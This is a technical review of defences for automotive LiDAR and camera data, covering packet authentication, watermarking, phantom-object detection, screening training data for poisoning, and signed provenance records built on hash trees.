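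Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC) comes from AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises much of the software in cars. The sending program adds an authentication tag and the receiving program checks it, so the protection stays intact through network switches. *Beyond Ethernet* (Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of millions of automotive systems have used SecOC over more than a decade. The paper describes SecOC's dependence on software as a drawback, which would matter more for a LiDAR sending thousands of packets a second than for occasional brake commands.

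SecOC often shortens its tags to save space in small messages, commonly to 24 bits. If an attacker sent random guesses at 1,280 packets a second and the receiver never reacted to failures, one would succeed on average every

2²⁴ / 1,280 ≈ 13,100 s

or 3.6 hours. For a LiDAR, this would corrupt one narrow slice of a single sweep, so the danger is small. But LiDAR packets have plenty of room for a full-length tag, which an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing.

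The authentication tag that a LiDAR adds to its own packets also passes through switches. It protects the data between the sensor's firmware and whichever program checks the tag, and it can stay with the packet in a recording. A MACsec tag can't, because the network chip removes it before the recorder receives the data. Checking an old LiDAR tag requires the key from that session, so an archive also needs signatures on its stored files.

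Many car cameras send raw images over dedicated links instead of Ethernet. The MIPI Alliance, an industry group that standardises camera interfaces, has published security specifications for these links. The processor can use the specifications to verify the image sensor's identity and check tags on the images and commands. Designers can protect only part of the data to reduce the workload, but this leaves the rest open to alteration.

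| Method | Data covered | Where protection starts | Where protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Ethernet frames on one cable | The sender's network chip | The next switch or computer |
| SecOC | Messages the designers select | The sending program | The receiving program |
| LiDAR packet signature | Point cloud packets | The sensor's firmware | The program that checks the tag, during the drive or later |
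| MIPI camera security | Images and camera commands | The image sensor | The processor that receives the images |

A LiDAR benefits from using both MACsec and packet signatures. If it used only packet signatures, an attacker on the network could add one false fragment to a large packet, and the receiver would reject the whole packet. MACsec discards the fragment on arrival. Packet signatures expose changes made by a compromised switch, which MACsec would miss. Protecting the camera's link also matters because the camera may be the only sensor that still shows an object an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data.

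### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

MACsec comes from office and data-centre networks, and the car industry has only recently agreed on how to use it. The OPEN Alliance, an industry group for automotive Ethernet, published the final *Automotive MACsec Specification* on 16 May 2025. A BMW engineer chairs the committee responsible for it, and the vice chair works for Ford.

Semiconductor Engineering's *10Base-T1S Ethernet And The Use Of MACsec For Link Security* describes a second specification from the same committee. The specification changes how devices agree on keys so they can react faster in a car. The article also says cheap, slow links will use a reduced version of MACsec. Those links carry only 10 megabits a second, far too little for the LiDARs discussed here.

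Software and chips are also becoming available. The OPEN Alliance has agreed to work with AUTOSAR on using its MACsec profile in standard car software. AUTOSAR had already issued its own guidance on this in 2023. A January 2025 note from Texas Instruments describes an automotive Ethernet chip with MACsec built in.

This is good evidence that carmakers and suppliers intend to use MACsec, but it doesn't show how many cars have it switched on. A chip that supports MACsec may ship with it disabled, just as Hesai's LiDARs come with their security features off. SecOC has a much longer record in production cars. Public figures for MIPI camera security and LiDAR packet signatures are hard to find.

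Carmakers may have a commercial reason to adopt MACsec quickly. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI-Defined Vehicles Increase Pressure On Auto Ethernet Reliability* reports that they also use it to avoid losing revenue to after-market devices. MACsec could make repairs harder, because an independent workshop would need a way to install keys in a replacement sensor.

### Hiding the check in the point cloud

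*Securing LiDAR Communication through Watermark-based Tampering Detection*, which Marazzi, Longari and colleagues presented in February 2024, proposes an alternative to tags. The sensor moves points slightly to hide a secret message in the point cloud, and the receiver checks that the message is still there.

The method cuts the space around the car into slabs of thickness T along each of the three axes. A slab that contains points stores one bit. The bit is 1 if the average position of the points is at or above the middle of the slab, and 0 if it is below. To change a bit, the sensor takes the points in the same half as the average and moves them by T/2 into the other half. When T is 10 cm, a point moves 5 cm along one axis, or up to

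5√3 ≈ 8.7 cm

if the message requires a move along all three.

The sensor generates the message from a secret key and the current time. The receiver has the same key and a synchronised clock, so it can compute which bit each slab should hold. The sensor skips empty slabs and puts the next bit in the next slab that contains points. If an attacker empties a slab or fills an empty one, the rest of the message shifts and no longer matches.

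The team tested the method on KITTI recordings. To simulate insertions, they copied objects from 14 sweeps to a thousand positions. With 10 cm slabs, the receiver detected 98.6% of these insertions. It also detected 64 of 68 removals, or 94.1%. With so few removals, the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 98%. There were no false alarms. On a laptop processor, hiding the message took up to 56 milliseconds per sweep, and checking it took up to 38.

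Thicker slabs farther from the car gave slightly worse detection, at 98.3% for insertions and 93.0% for removals. The average time to hide the message also rose slightly, so this version had little advantage.

Marazzi and colleagues' three reasons for preferring a watermark to a MAC are unconvincing for LiDAR packets. They argue that a watermark needs no extra bandwidth, takes little computing and shows which part of the scene has changed. But a MAC tag adds only 0.25% to an Ouster packet, and a processor that hashes 300 megabytes a second can check a packet in about 0.04 milliseconds, or a whole sweep in roughly 5 milliseconds. A failed tag also locates the change, because each packet covers a known slice of the scene, 2.8° wide on that sensor. The watermark can be more precise, because it also indicates distance and height.

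The watermark would be awkward to build into a LiDAR. The sensor normally sends each packet as soon as it is full, but it would have to wait for a complete sweep to calculate the averages. Hiding the message would then take up to another 56 milliseconds, or longer on a processor slower than the laptop's. The sensor would also need a different and probably larger packet format. KITTI stores each point as x, y and z coordinates, but LiDAR packets usually contain only distances at fixed angles, which can't record a sideways move.

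The lack of false alarms may not carry over to a car either. The team worked with complete files, but a real network sometimes loses packets. The missing points could change an average or empty a slab, and the receiver would wrongly report tampering. With a separate tag on each packet, losing one doesn't prevent the receiver from checking the others.

The scheme may also have a more basic weakness, because anyone who knows how the slabs are arranged can calculate the averages and read the hidden bits without the key. An attacker who intercepts a sweep might be able to alter the scene and then restore the same bits. Marazzi and colleagues argue that this is risky for the attacker because each point affects three bits, one per axis. But moving a point along one axis doesn't change its position on the other two, so the bits may be easier to restore than they suggest. They did not test such an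 attack. The same attack would fail against a MAC, because the attacker couldn't compute a new tag.

The main disadvantage for training data is that the watermark alters the measurements. The team ran PointPillars on 16 sweeps with and without the watermark. In the worst cases, a detected box shifted by 8.7 cm, changed in length by 11.5 cm and turned by 3°. With the thicker slabs, the largest shift was 17 cm and the largest change in length was 26 cm. Errors of several centimetres may be acceptable on the road, but the displaced points would stay in the recording. The receiver can't undo the changes, because the moved points mix with points already in that half of the slab. The message also changes with each sweep, so a flat wall could appear to jump back and forth by 5 cm. Nobody appears to have tested how this affects a model trained on such data.

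A watermark might still help in an older system whose messages have no room for a tag. For a new LiDAR, a MAC is better because it leaves every point where the sensor measured it.

### False light, compromised sensors and stolen keys

A valid authentication tag doesn't rule out false light or malicious code in the sensor, and someone who has stolen the key can produce a valid tag for forged data. An investigator who finds a phantom object in an authenticated packet can't tell from the tag which of these caused it. The camera recording may show that the object wasn't there, and attestation may reveal unapproved firmware, but a stolen key leaves no trace in the data.

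An attacker could steal keys from the driving computer, which has a copy of the key for every sensor it checks, and possibly from the workshop tools that pair replacement sensors. Storing the keys in a protected chip stops an attacker from copying them, but someone who controls the computer may still be able to use the chip to create authentication tags.

If each sensor has its own key, a stolen key affects only one car, and a workshop can replace it. Trust in the car's recordings is harder to restore, because a thief who also has the random numbers from an old session can compute its session key, alter the recording and give every packet a new, valid tag. After the theft, tags made with that key no longer prove that recordings are unaltered, including earlier ones, unless the developer had already stored independent evidence of their contents.

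## Screening recordings for false data

A phantom made by a laser, a mirror or malicious firmware can arrive in packets with valid tags, so developers have to look for it in the measurements. They can check a suspicious object against the geometry of the LiDAR scan, earlier sweeps, the car's other sensors and recordings from nearby cars. Each check misses different kinds of false data.

### Physical plausibility

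A density check uses the points inside a detected box and their distance from the sensor. If neighbouring beams are Δα apart horizontally and Δε apart vertically, in radians, a flat surface of width w and height h at distance r should return about

n = wh / (r² Δα Δε)

points. With beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high returns about 1,100 points at 10 m and 280 at 20 m. The check would flag the 60-point cars that Sun and colleagues used to fool detectors. It would miss the false person that malicious firmware drew in the 2026 experiment, because the code spaced the points correctly. It can also flag real cars that are very dark or partly hidden.

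A shadow check looks at the ground behind the object. A solid object blocks the beams that hit it, so no ground points should appear there. For a sensor at height H and a lower object of height h at distance r, the shadow has length

s = rh / (H − h)

A barrel 1 m tall, standing 10 m from a sensor 2 m above the road, should leave a 10 m gap in the ground points behind it. A sparse phantom fails this test because most beams pass between its points and hit the road beyond. An attacker who rewrites packets can pass it without extra effort, because overwriting the distance of every beam that would have hit the phantom also erases the ground points behind it.

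Sun and colleagues proposed CARLO, a defence that checks occlusion by examining the wedge of space between the sensor and the edges of a detected box. The object is suspect if the box contains few points and nothing in front of it could have caused the gaps. The method depends on the detector drawing the box accurately, which is difficult for small or distant objects.

Mirrors are a harder problem, since the sensor has correctly timed its own light and the phantom has the shape of a real object. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for the mirror. The software finds large flat surfaces in each sweep and looks for points that seem to lie behind them. If a surface is opaque, the sensor can't see through it, so the light from those points must have been reflected. The software also checks brightness, because the light hits the mirror on the way out and on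 the way back. A mirror that reflects a share ρ of the light leaves the phantom with only ρ² of the real object's brightness, or 64% for a mirror that reflects 80%. The software removes the points only after the evidence has persisted over several sweeps.

On nine real recordings of the mirror attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and left 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points untouched. Of the points it removed, 98.3% belonged to the phantom. These results are strong, but three of MirrorGuard's developers also helped develop the attack used in the recordings. The method covers only phantoms made by a single, stationary flat mirror, not mirrors that hide objects, curved or moving mirrors, or the effects of weather. Windows could also be difficult, because a LiDAR can detect real objects through glass.

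### Consistency over time

Real objects usually move smoothly and stay in view for a while, whereas a phantom may appear from nowhere. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, use this difference without relying on an object detector. ADoPT's only input is the raw point clouds, and it works in three steps:

1. It keeps the last ten sweeps, about one second of data, and estimates how each point moved between them.
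2. It shifts the old points to where they should be now and lays the new sweep over them.
3. It groups neighbouring points and discards every group that contains an old point. The remaining groups have no history. If they score above a threshold, ADoPT flags the sweep.

False points can disrupt the first step by attracting old points that belong to something else. To limit this, ADoPT chooses the motion that minimises

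L = L_match + 2 L_coherence

The first term measures how far the shifted points are from their nearest neighbours in the next sweep, and vice versa. The second penalises points in the same cluster for moving differently, since the parts of a car normally travel together.

Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with CARLO and with 3D-TC2, which predicts how detected objects will move and compares the prediction with the detector's next boxes. They used nuScenes recordings with simulated phantoms of up to 200 points (dense) or 64 points (sparse). The table shows the share of unaltered sweeps each method wrongly flagged and the share of altered sweeps it caught.

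| Result | ADoPT | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | CARLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense test: false alarms | 4.5% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 47.2% |
| Dense test: false pedestrians caught | 95.2% | 47.5% | 56.9% | 48.0% |
| Dense test: false cyclists caught | 98.3% | 45.8% | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Dense test: false cars caught | 97.2% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 48.0% |
| Sparse test: false alarms | 9.3% | 16.3% | 16.6% | 47.9% |
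| Sparse test: false cars caught | 85.4% | 84.2% | 53.5% | 54.4% |

ADoPT detected over 85% of altered sweeps in every test, with a false alarm rate below 10%. CARLO did little better than guessing. ADoPT's advantage was largest for pedestrians, where the detectors' bounding boxes are least reliable.

The two sets of ADoPT figures come from different settings. A group needed at least 17 points in the dense test and 9 in the sparse one, and the permitted distance between points also differed. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to run both versions, and the combined false-alarm rate could reach 13.8%.

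A more serious limitation is that each phantom appeared in only one sweep. A longer-lasting phantom would become part of the history and so look legitimate. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points immediately to prevent this. But a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also has no history. If the software deleted the pedestrian's first points, the next ones would also look new, and it might keep deleting them. ADoPT also misses phantoms attached to real objects, and Cho and colleagues leave detecting removed objects to future work. Malicious firmware that moves a phantom smoothly from sweep to sweep would probably evade any check of this kind after the phantom first appears.

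### Agreement between sensors

Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compares LiDAR distances with distances calculated from two cameras. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images. The difference, called disparity, is

d = fb/z

where f is the cameras' focal length in pixels, b is the distance between them and z is the distance to the object. The software converts the LiDAR distances to disparities too and compares the two sets pixel by pixel. It counts a mismatch if they differ by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. If the share of mismatched pixels exceeds a threshold set using clean recordings, the software reports an attack.

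Zhang tested this on 1,000 sets of KITTI recordings with simulated attacks on every combination of the three sensors. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the method detected 99.9% of attacks on average. A simpler check that compared detected objects found only 60% to 65% of attacks.

These alterations were large, though. The false LiDAR object was 2.5 m wide and 6 to 10 m away, and the bright spot on a camera image was at least as tall as the image. In normal driving, up to about 20% of the pixels could already disagree. A false pedestrian 30 m away covers well under 1% of them, so it would probably not push the total over the threshold. Distance also makes a false object harder to detect. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 0.5 m apart, a phantom at 60 m has a disparity of 5.8 pixels and a wall behind it at 100 m has 3.5, which is too small a difference to count as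 a mismatch.

A mirror could defeat even a very precise comparison of camera and LiDAR distances. A pair of cameras would place the reflected object behind the mirror, as would the LiDAR, so in principle their measurements of this phantom object would agree.

A mismatch between two sensors looks the same whether the LiDAR shows a phantom object or the camera has missed a person, as in the fusion tests under packet attack. Telling the two cases apart takes more comparisons, which Zhang makes with a LiDAR and three cameras. Each check uses the third camera as a reference and compares two distance maps, each made from that camera and one other sensor.

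| Sensor under attack | LiDAR and camera 1 | LiDAR and camera 2 | Cameras 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| LiDAR | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Camera 1 | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Camera 2 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera 3 | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

Each case has its own pattern, and Zhang identified the attacked sensor correctly in 98% of tests. With n cameras, the method can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors, so at least three sensors must be intact. If someone attacked both the LiDAR and camera 1 in the four-sensor system, all three comparisons would fail and the software would wrongly identify camera 3 as the attacked sensor.

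Sensors can also disagree without an attack. Yahia and colleagues point out that darkness and occlusion often cause harmless mismatches, yet cross-sensor checks treat mismatches as rare signs of spoofing. A developer can also consider other evidence, such as a failed attestation check or a camera known to perform poorly at night, but this only makes one explanation more likely.

### Agreement between vehicles

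A roadside laser usually affects one car, so other cars nearby should have accurate recordings of the same place. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes software that compares a car's point cloud with those of its neighbours. For each neighbour, the software maps the areas that contain an object or are hidden behind one. If the first car's point cloud shows an object where a neighbour has a clear view of empty ground, the object is false.

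The team verified the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, assuming at most one attack and one spoofed LiDAR at a time. The proof also assumes that no object is hidden behind another, which is often untrue on a busy street. A phantom in a hidden area would be hard to rule out, since the neighbour can't see whether anything is there.

Sharing the data is another obstacle. Zhang argues that no mobile network could carry every car's full point cloud, and proposes sending only the parts around possible objects. Two cars may also see opposite sides of the same vehicle, so his software makes the views comparable by filling in the missing side with a mirror image of the visible one. This works because vehicles are roughly symmetrical. His results are preliminary.

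Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, estimate how far to trust each car or roadside unit, and each object they report. They assume that an attacker may control a participant with valid cryptographic keys. MATE, the multi-agent trust estimator, represents trust as a probability distribution with two parameters, α for supporting evidence and β for contrary evidence. The average trust is

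α / (α + β)

Each participant's LiDAR data shows which areas it can see, so MATE doesn't penalise a car for missing an object behind a truck. MATE adds a participant's trust to an object's α if the participant reports the object, and to the object's β if the participant should have seen it but didn't.

Suppose an object starts with α = β = 2, an average trust of 0.5. One car with a trust of 0.5 reports the object, while two cars with a trust of 0.9 have a clear view but don't detect it. α rises to 2.5 and β to 3.8, so trust in the object falls to 0.40. MATE can also give contrary evidence extra weight, so that trust is harder to gain than to lose. If it counts three times, trust falls to 0.25 instead. MATE then lowers its trust in the car that reported the object and gives that car less influence over the shared picture.

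Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA with four participants. When one reported false objects, MATE removed 94% of the error the attack had added to the shared picture. When two did, it removed 76% on average. It also identified a participant when an attacker was hiding real objects from that participant's data, even though the other participants' data had already filled the gap.

MATE gives one score to a whole car, so a low score does not identify which sensor is at fault. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that participants who coordinate could confirm each other's phantom objects, and that MATE can't assess an object that only one participant sees. They did not test an attacker who also falsifies the area a participant claims to see. Scoring each of a car's sensors separately would also be difficult when only one sensor sees an object, because a car has only a few sensors that cover the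 same area.

### When most flagged clips are genuine

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if false data are rare. Suppose a developer has a million clips, each a short stretch of driving, and 1,000 of them contain false data. As an illustration, take a check that just meets ADoPT's two limits, catching 85% of false clips and wrongly flagging 10% of sound ones. It finds

0.85 × 1,000 = 850

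false clips and also flags

0.10 × 999,000 = 99,900

sound ones. Only 850 of the 100,750 flagged clips, or 0.84%, are false. ADoPT's better results against dense phantoms, roughly 95% and 4.5%, would raise this share to only about 2%.

At two minutes per clip, reviewing every flagged clip would take about 3,400 hours, or two years' work for one person. The reviewer would see almost 120 valid clips for every false one and could easily stop paying attention. The other 150 false clips would never reach the reviewer. For half of the flagged clips to be false, the check would have to wrongly flag fewer than one valid clip in 1,000.

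The real numbers could be worse, because ADoPT's rates apply to single sweeps. Checking a 20-second clip twice a second covers 40 sweeps. If errors in different sweeps were independent, a 4.5% false-alarm rate would flag at least one sweep in 84% of untampered clips. Developers would therefore need to require several flagged sweeps before flagging a clip, which would let short attacks through.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same 85% and 10% rates, running it on the flagged clips would leave about 720 false clips and 9,990 sound ones, so nearly 7% would be false. Counting flags by car may help more. Suppose the million clips come from 200 cars, and all 1,000 false ones come from the same car. An ordinary car would have about 500 flagged clips, while the compromised one would have 1,250. Engineers could spot that difference before anyone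 watched a clip, although routes with unusual scenery would also produce high counts. Counting flags by car would not help if the false clips were spread evenly across the fleet.

Automatically deleting every flagged clip would discard 10% of the valid data, probably including some of the most useful clips. Developers collect data partly to capture rare events, and these can look like false data. A child who runs out from between parked cars appears suddenly, as a phantom object would. An overturned truck has an odd shape, and a cyclist in the dark may be visible to the LiDAR but not the camera. It is safer to set flagged clips aside, review first those that would most affect braking or steering, and keep the rare ones that a second source confirms.

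### Screening the assembled dataset

Developers can also look for poisoned examples after combining recordings and labels. Most standard methods come from image classification, where each example has one label. They are harder to apply to LiDAR scenes because each scene contains many objects.

**Outlier detection** looks for points or examples that differ from the rest. A simple version removes points unusually far from their neighbours, but it can erase a distant pedestrian, who returns only a few scattered points, and leave a dense trigger intact. Parsons and Li note that several stronger cleaning methods were designed for single objects with a few thousand points, while a driving scene has around 100,000.

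**Inspecting activations** means running the training examples through the trained model and recording the numbers it computes internally. Examples with the same label should produce similar numbers. If some of them form a separate group, the model may be recognising those examples by a trigger. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the numbers vary most and flags the examples that lie farthest along it. In a driving scene, the trigger may affect only a small part of these numbers, and researchers have not settled whether to compare whole scenes, objects or detected boxes.

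**Trigger searches** test a trained model to find the smallest change that makes many different inputs produce the same wrong answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. The search is harder with LiDAR than with images because it can try image patches of limited size, while a LiDAR trigger could have almost any shape, position or material. It is also harder with a detector, which reports a varying number of boxes instead of one class.

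**Retraining without suspect data** means removing the flagged examples and training the model again. This is expensive, and it may not work if some poison remains. In Chaturvedi and colleagues' tests, MOBA, the attack with a reflective patch, still shrank VoxelNet's boxes by 70% when the poisoning rate was a third of that in the main tests. Screening that removed two-thirds of the poisoned frames could therefore leave most of the effect. A developer who didn't know the trigger would also struggle to confirm that the backdoor was gone. Other methods repair the model instead, for example by removing artificial neurons that stay inactive on clean data.

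Neither Chaturvedi and colleagues nor Parsons and Li tested any defence against their attacks, and nobody else appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. It is therefore unknown how well screening would work against MOBA or MIRAGE, Parsons and Li's attack with correct labels.

Parsons and Li expect standard methods to struggle because the labels in MIRAGE are correct, which leaves a reviewer no contradiction to find, and because an attacker can shape the cluster to evade a known filter. They also doubt that searching for very bright points would work, because road signs produce them too. They cite a survey in which rotating the point cloud was the best simple defence on average, but such changes gave little protection once the attacker knew about them. These arguments are reasonable, but they come from the attack's designers and need testing.

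The files from Parsons and Li's experiment might be easier to screen than one would expect from the arguments. They added points to finished scenes without removing the points behind them, so some directions could contain more points than a real beam can return. They also made four copies of each trigger point, millimetres apart, while a LiDAR's beams are centimetres apart at 10 m. Checking the points against the sensor's geometry might reveal both faults, but it would not help against a real reflective object that produced the same effect. MOBA's poisoned labels should be easier to find, because a box much smaller than a car doesn't fit the points inside it. An independent detector trained on trusted data could check the boxes automatically.

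### Screening offline and in a moving car

A car whose LiDAR makes ten sweeps a second has about 100 milliseconds to check each one. MirrorGuard takes 59 milliseconds on average on an ordinary processor, so it could keep up. ADoPT takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 63 m. Cho and colleagues cut this to 0.7 seconds, or 21 m, by using fewer points, but detection fell to about 87% of its original level.

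The same delay matters much less in an archive. At 2.1 seconds per sweep, checking 40 sweeps in each of a million clips would take one computer 2.7 years, but 100 computers could finish in ten days. Offline software can also use sweeps recorded after the suspicious one. An object that appears suddenly and then walks across the road for five seconds is more likely to be a real pedestrian than a one-sweep phantom. Recordings from other days can help verify parked objects and walls, but not a pedestrian who was there only once.

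Only the car can act on a warning before an accident, for example by slowing down. It can also save evidence that would otherwise be lost. For instance, if it detects jamming and its sensor makes the full waveform available, it could store that waveform, which the method in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* needs.

The two kinds of screening can interfere with each other. If MirrorGuard deletes a phantom before the data reach the recorder, the archive contains neither the false object nor evidence of an attack. The recorder should keep the original point cloud and store the list of deleted points separately, so developers can train on the cleaned version and still investigate the sensor's original output.

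## Provenance records and what standards require

Deciding whether a suspicious clip is false often depends on facts that are not in the point cloud, such as which LiDAR recorded it, which firmware that LiDAR was running and who has edited the file since. A provenance record stores those facts in a form that other people can check. If a sensor later turns out to be compromised, the developer can also use the record to find every dataset and model that used its data.

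### What the record contains

| Stage | Contents of the record | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Sensor serial number, attested firmware, settings, calibration version, time source and clock error | The car's recorder |
| Recording | A hash of each chunk of data, the number of chunks, start and end times | The car's recorder |
| Conversion | Hashes of the input and output, the program used and its settings | The computer that ran the program |
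| Labelling | Old and new labels, the annotator or the version of the labelling model | The annotator or labelling service |
| Dataset | The clips and labels in this version, and the reason for each addition or removal | The person who maintains the dataset |
| Training | Dataset version, starting model, hash of the finished model | The training system |

The firmware entry should come from attestation, because a compromised sensor can report any version number. The record should track both the sensor's serial number and the car's, since workshops move sensors between cars.

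Each entry includes the hash of each entry it builds on, so an engineer can trace a model back to the sensors that recorded its training data. *Attestream* (2026), a design for distributing training data, links records this way. A supplier registers a dataset's hash before delivering it, and both supplier and recipient sign the record of each delivery. A model's record points to the deliveries used to train it and to any earlier model it was developed from. Having both parties sign would suit a driving company that sends recordings to a labelling contractor, because neither could later deny what it had sent or received.

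The car should sign its recordings as early as possible. *AI-Powered Anomaly Detection with Blockchain for Real-Time Security and Reliability* (2025) proposes giving each vehicle its own key to sign hashes of important sensor measurements. If the LiDAR authenticates its packets, the recorder can check the packets first and store the result.

### Proving that one sweep belongs to a recording

If a whole recording has a single signature, anyone checking one sweep has to read the entire file. A hash tree (or Merkle tree) avoids this. Suppose a LiDAR produces 254 megabits a second and its recording is split into chunks of one sweep, about 3.2 megabytes each. A recording of 1,048,576 chunks then covers 29 hours of driving and takes up 3.3 terabytes.

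The recorder computes a 32-byte hash of each chunk. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

h_parent = H(h_left ‖ h_right)

This leaves 524,288 hashes. The recorder pairs those up in the same way, and after 20 rounds in total one hash remains, the root. The car signs the root together with the capture details.

To prove that a particular sweep belongs to the recording, the developer supplies the sweep, its position and the hash it was paired with in each round. That takes

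log₂(1,048,576) × 32 bytes = 20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The verifier hashes the sweep, combines the result with the 20 supplied hashes in order, and compares the final value with the signed root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses the same kind of proof to show that a document was part of a training set.

A signed list of every chunk's hash would also work, but it would take up 34 megabytes. In a hash chain, where each hash includes the previous one, checking the first sweep against the final hash would take about a million steps. For this reason, *MultiChain Blockchain Data Provenance for Deterministic Stream Processing with Kafka Streams* (2026) recommends hash trees over chains for large numbers of records. It used a tree to verify results computed from weather data.

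Waiting 29 hours to sign the root would leave a lot of data unprotected. The recorder could instead build a smaller tree each minute and include the previous minute's root in what it signs. A crash would then leave at most a minute unsigned, and deleting a minute from the middle would break the sequence. Signing once a minute also makes quantum-resistant signatures practical, even though they are much larger than ordinary ones. One NIST standard, ML-DSA, needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature, which is negligible beside the 1.9 gigabytes this LiDAR produces in a minute.

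A thief who steals the car's signing key could alter an old recording, build a new tree and sign its root. To prevent this, the developer must already have stored the original root somewhere the thief can't change it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoned sound data, suggests an append-only log, such as a blockchain or the version-control system git. Git is a weak choice if one company controls every copy, because the company's administrators can rewrite the history. Blockchains don't rely on a single keeper, but *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) points out that storing large files on them is too expensive, so such systems store only hashes and file identifiers there. A driving company could get much of the same benefit by sending its roots to an outside auditor every day.

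A hash tree can also locate a change. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees* compares the tree of an altered dataset with that of an authentic copy to find the affected row, column or part of a model. For the 29-hour recording, an engineer who had kept the original tree could follow the mismatched hashes from the root to a single altered sweep in 20 steps. The whole tree takes up only 67 megabytes. Restoring the sweep would still require a backup.

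### Blurred faces, compressed images and corrected labels

Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash, whether an attacker or an engineer made the change. Developers routinely blur faces and number plates, compress camera images and convert LiDAR packets into 3D points. These edits leave files that no longer match the hash the car signed. The exception is lossless compression when the hash covers the uncompressed data, because decompressing the file restores every bit.

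A signed processing record reconnects the two. The computer that makes the edit signs

σ = Sign(H(input), H(program), H(settings), H(output))

The input hash matches the car's signed recording, and the output hash matches the new file. If the developer has kept the original, an auditor can rerun the program on it and compare the results. This works only if the program gives exactly the same output each time. Graphics processors do not guarantee that, because they may add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding.

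Privacy rules may require the developer to delete the unblurred images, and then nobody can repeat the edit. Hashing each image in small tiles partly solves this problem. A 1,920 by 1,080 image divides into 144 tiles, each 120 pixels square. If a face covers three tiles, the other 141 can still match the hashes the car signed, provided that the blurring software leaves them untouched and the developer stores them without lossy compression. An auditor would then have to trust the blurring computer only for the three blurred tiles.

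A zero-knowledge proof could cover those three tiles too. It shows that an output came from running a stated program on a signed input, without revealing the input. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a method that combines such proofs with microphones that sign their recordings, so listeners can verify later edits. Producing the proofs takes far more computing than making the edits, so terabytes of driving data would be much harder to handle than audio.

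Labels need separate treatment because developers correct them often. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the hash of each training example covers its identifier, its label y and its files:

ℓ = H(id ‖ y ‖ H(recording) ‖ H(features))

If someone flips one label, the dataset's root changes, and the training program stops before loading any data. A legitimate correction has the same effect, so the developer has to issue a new dataset version with a new signed root. The tree that the car signed remains valid because it covers only sensor data. Keeping the old labels lets the developer undo a batch of corrections if the labelling model turns out to be faulty.

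Training adds one more complication, since the program normally shuffles examples from several suppliers. *Sentry* (2025) uses a hash whose values can be added together. For each supplier it keeps a running total

D = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are that supplier's examples. Addition gives the same answer in any order, so after one complete pass the total should match the one the supplier signed. The developer can't make the full comparison until the pass is finished. If it fails, the model has already learned from the altered data, and the developer should discard that training run.

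### After the discovery of a compromised sensor

Take a developer with 200 cars that each record 20 clips a day on 250 days a year, or a million clips in all. An audit finds malicious firmware in 12 LiDARs. With a complete record, the investigation could proceed as follows:

1. The developer blocks recordings from the 12 sensors from new training runs but keeps them, along with the sensors and their logs, as evidence.
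2. Attestation results show when each sensor last ran approved firmware. Here, the malicious version ran for at most 40 recording days, which leaves 12 × 40 × 20 = 9,600 suspect clips.
3. Conversion and labelling records identify everything made from those clips, including edited copies, automatic labels and generated scenes.
4. Dataset and training records identify the dataset versions that contain this material, the models trained on them and any later models built from those.
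5. The developer creates a new dataset version without the suspect material and retrains, starting from a model saved before any of it was used.
6. Software version records show which cars are running an affected model, so the developer can restrict or update them.

If the record contained serial numbers but no firmware history, the developer would have to suspect a full year's recordings from the 12 sensors, or 60,000 clips. If it contained neither, all one million clips would be suspect. Frequent attestation also narrows the search, because if a sensor is checked only once a month, up to a month of its intact recordings could fall under suspicion.

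Step 4 can become unmanageable. If an affected model labelled recordings from other cars, its mistakes may have spread to data that never came from the 12 sensors. Developers who use each model to label data for the next could find that nearly every recent model traces back to the suspect clips. They could see this in the record, but not how much damage was done. A reasonable way to find out is to relabel a sample of the recordings from other cars with an older, unaffected model and compare the two sets of labels.

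A file of plain x, y and z coordinates doesn't identify the sensor that made it, so without a provenance record, engineers couldn't tell which files came from a sensor with compromised firmware. They could search for visible phantoms, but they would have little chance of finding clips from which the firmware had removed a pedestrian. They also couldn't show a regulator or a court that the data they kept came from other sensors.

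### Is a record of false data worth keeping?

Sensor data containing a phantom object can have a perfect provenance record, just as it can have a valid signature. *MultiChain Blockchain Data Provenance for Deterministic Stream Processing with Kafka Streams*, the paper on weather data, acknowledges that hash chains and trees guarantee integrity without explaining meaning. A record could even do harm if reviewers treat signed clips as verified and examine them less carefully.

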